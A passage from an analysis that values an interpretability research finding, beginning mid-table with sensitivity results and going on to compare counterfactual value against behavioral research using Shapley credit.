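| Chance of never: 5% or 50% | $3.2 million or $3.8 million | 73% or 86% |
| Rediscovery rate: 50% or 5% | $2.2 million or $4.0 million | 51% or 91% |
| Discount rate: 10% or 2% | $3.1 million or $3.6 million | 78% or 77% |
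| Deadline: 2 or 10 years | $1.7 million or $5.0 million | 89% or 64% |

The deadline has the largest effect on the dollar value, mainly because it determines how long the finding is useful. The rediscovery rate has the largest effect on the share. The discount rate, which mattered a lot when benefits lasted forever, hardly changes the share when they last only five years. For a finding like this one, asking developers how long they expect to use the training method and asking behavioral researchers what they were working on would be more useful than debating the discount rate.

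The middle estimate also depends on the comparison world. If interpretability's researchers moved into behavioral research and raised the rediscovery rate from 15% to 30%, the estimate would fall from $3.4 million to $2.8 million. If the rate stayed at 15% but a behavioral finding supplied only 70% of the benefit, the estimate would rise to $3.7 million.

We can also apply the Shapley value to the middle case. Interpretability alone would produce the full $4.4 million. Behavioral research alone would make the finding later or not at all, and would produce $1.0 million, which is the full value minus the $3.4 million counterfactual value. Interpretability's Shapley credit is then $3.9 million, and behavioral research's is $0.5 million, even though it didn't make the finding. Someone deciding whether interpretability was worth funding should use the $3.4 million, because the world would have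 had the other $1.0 million anyway.
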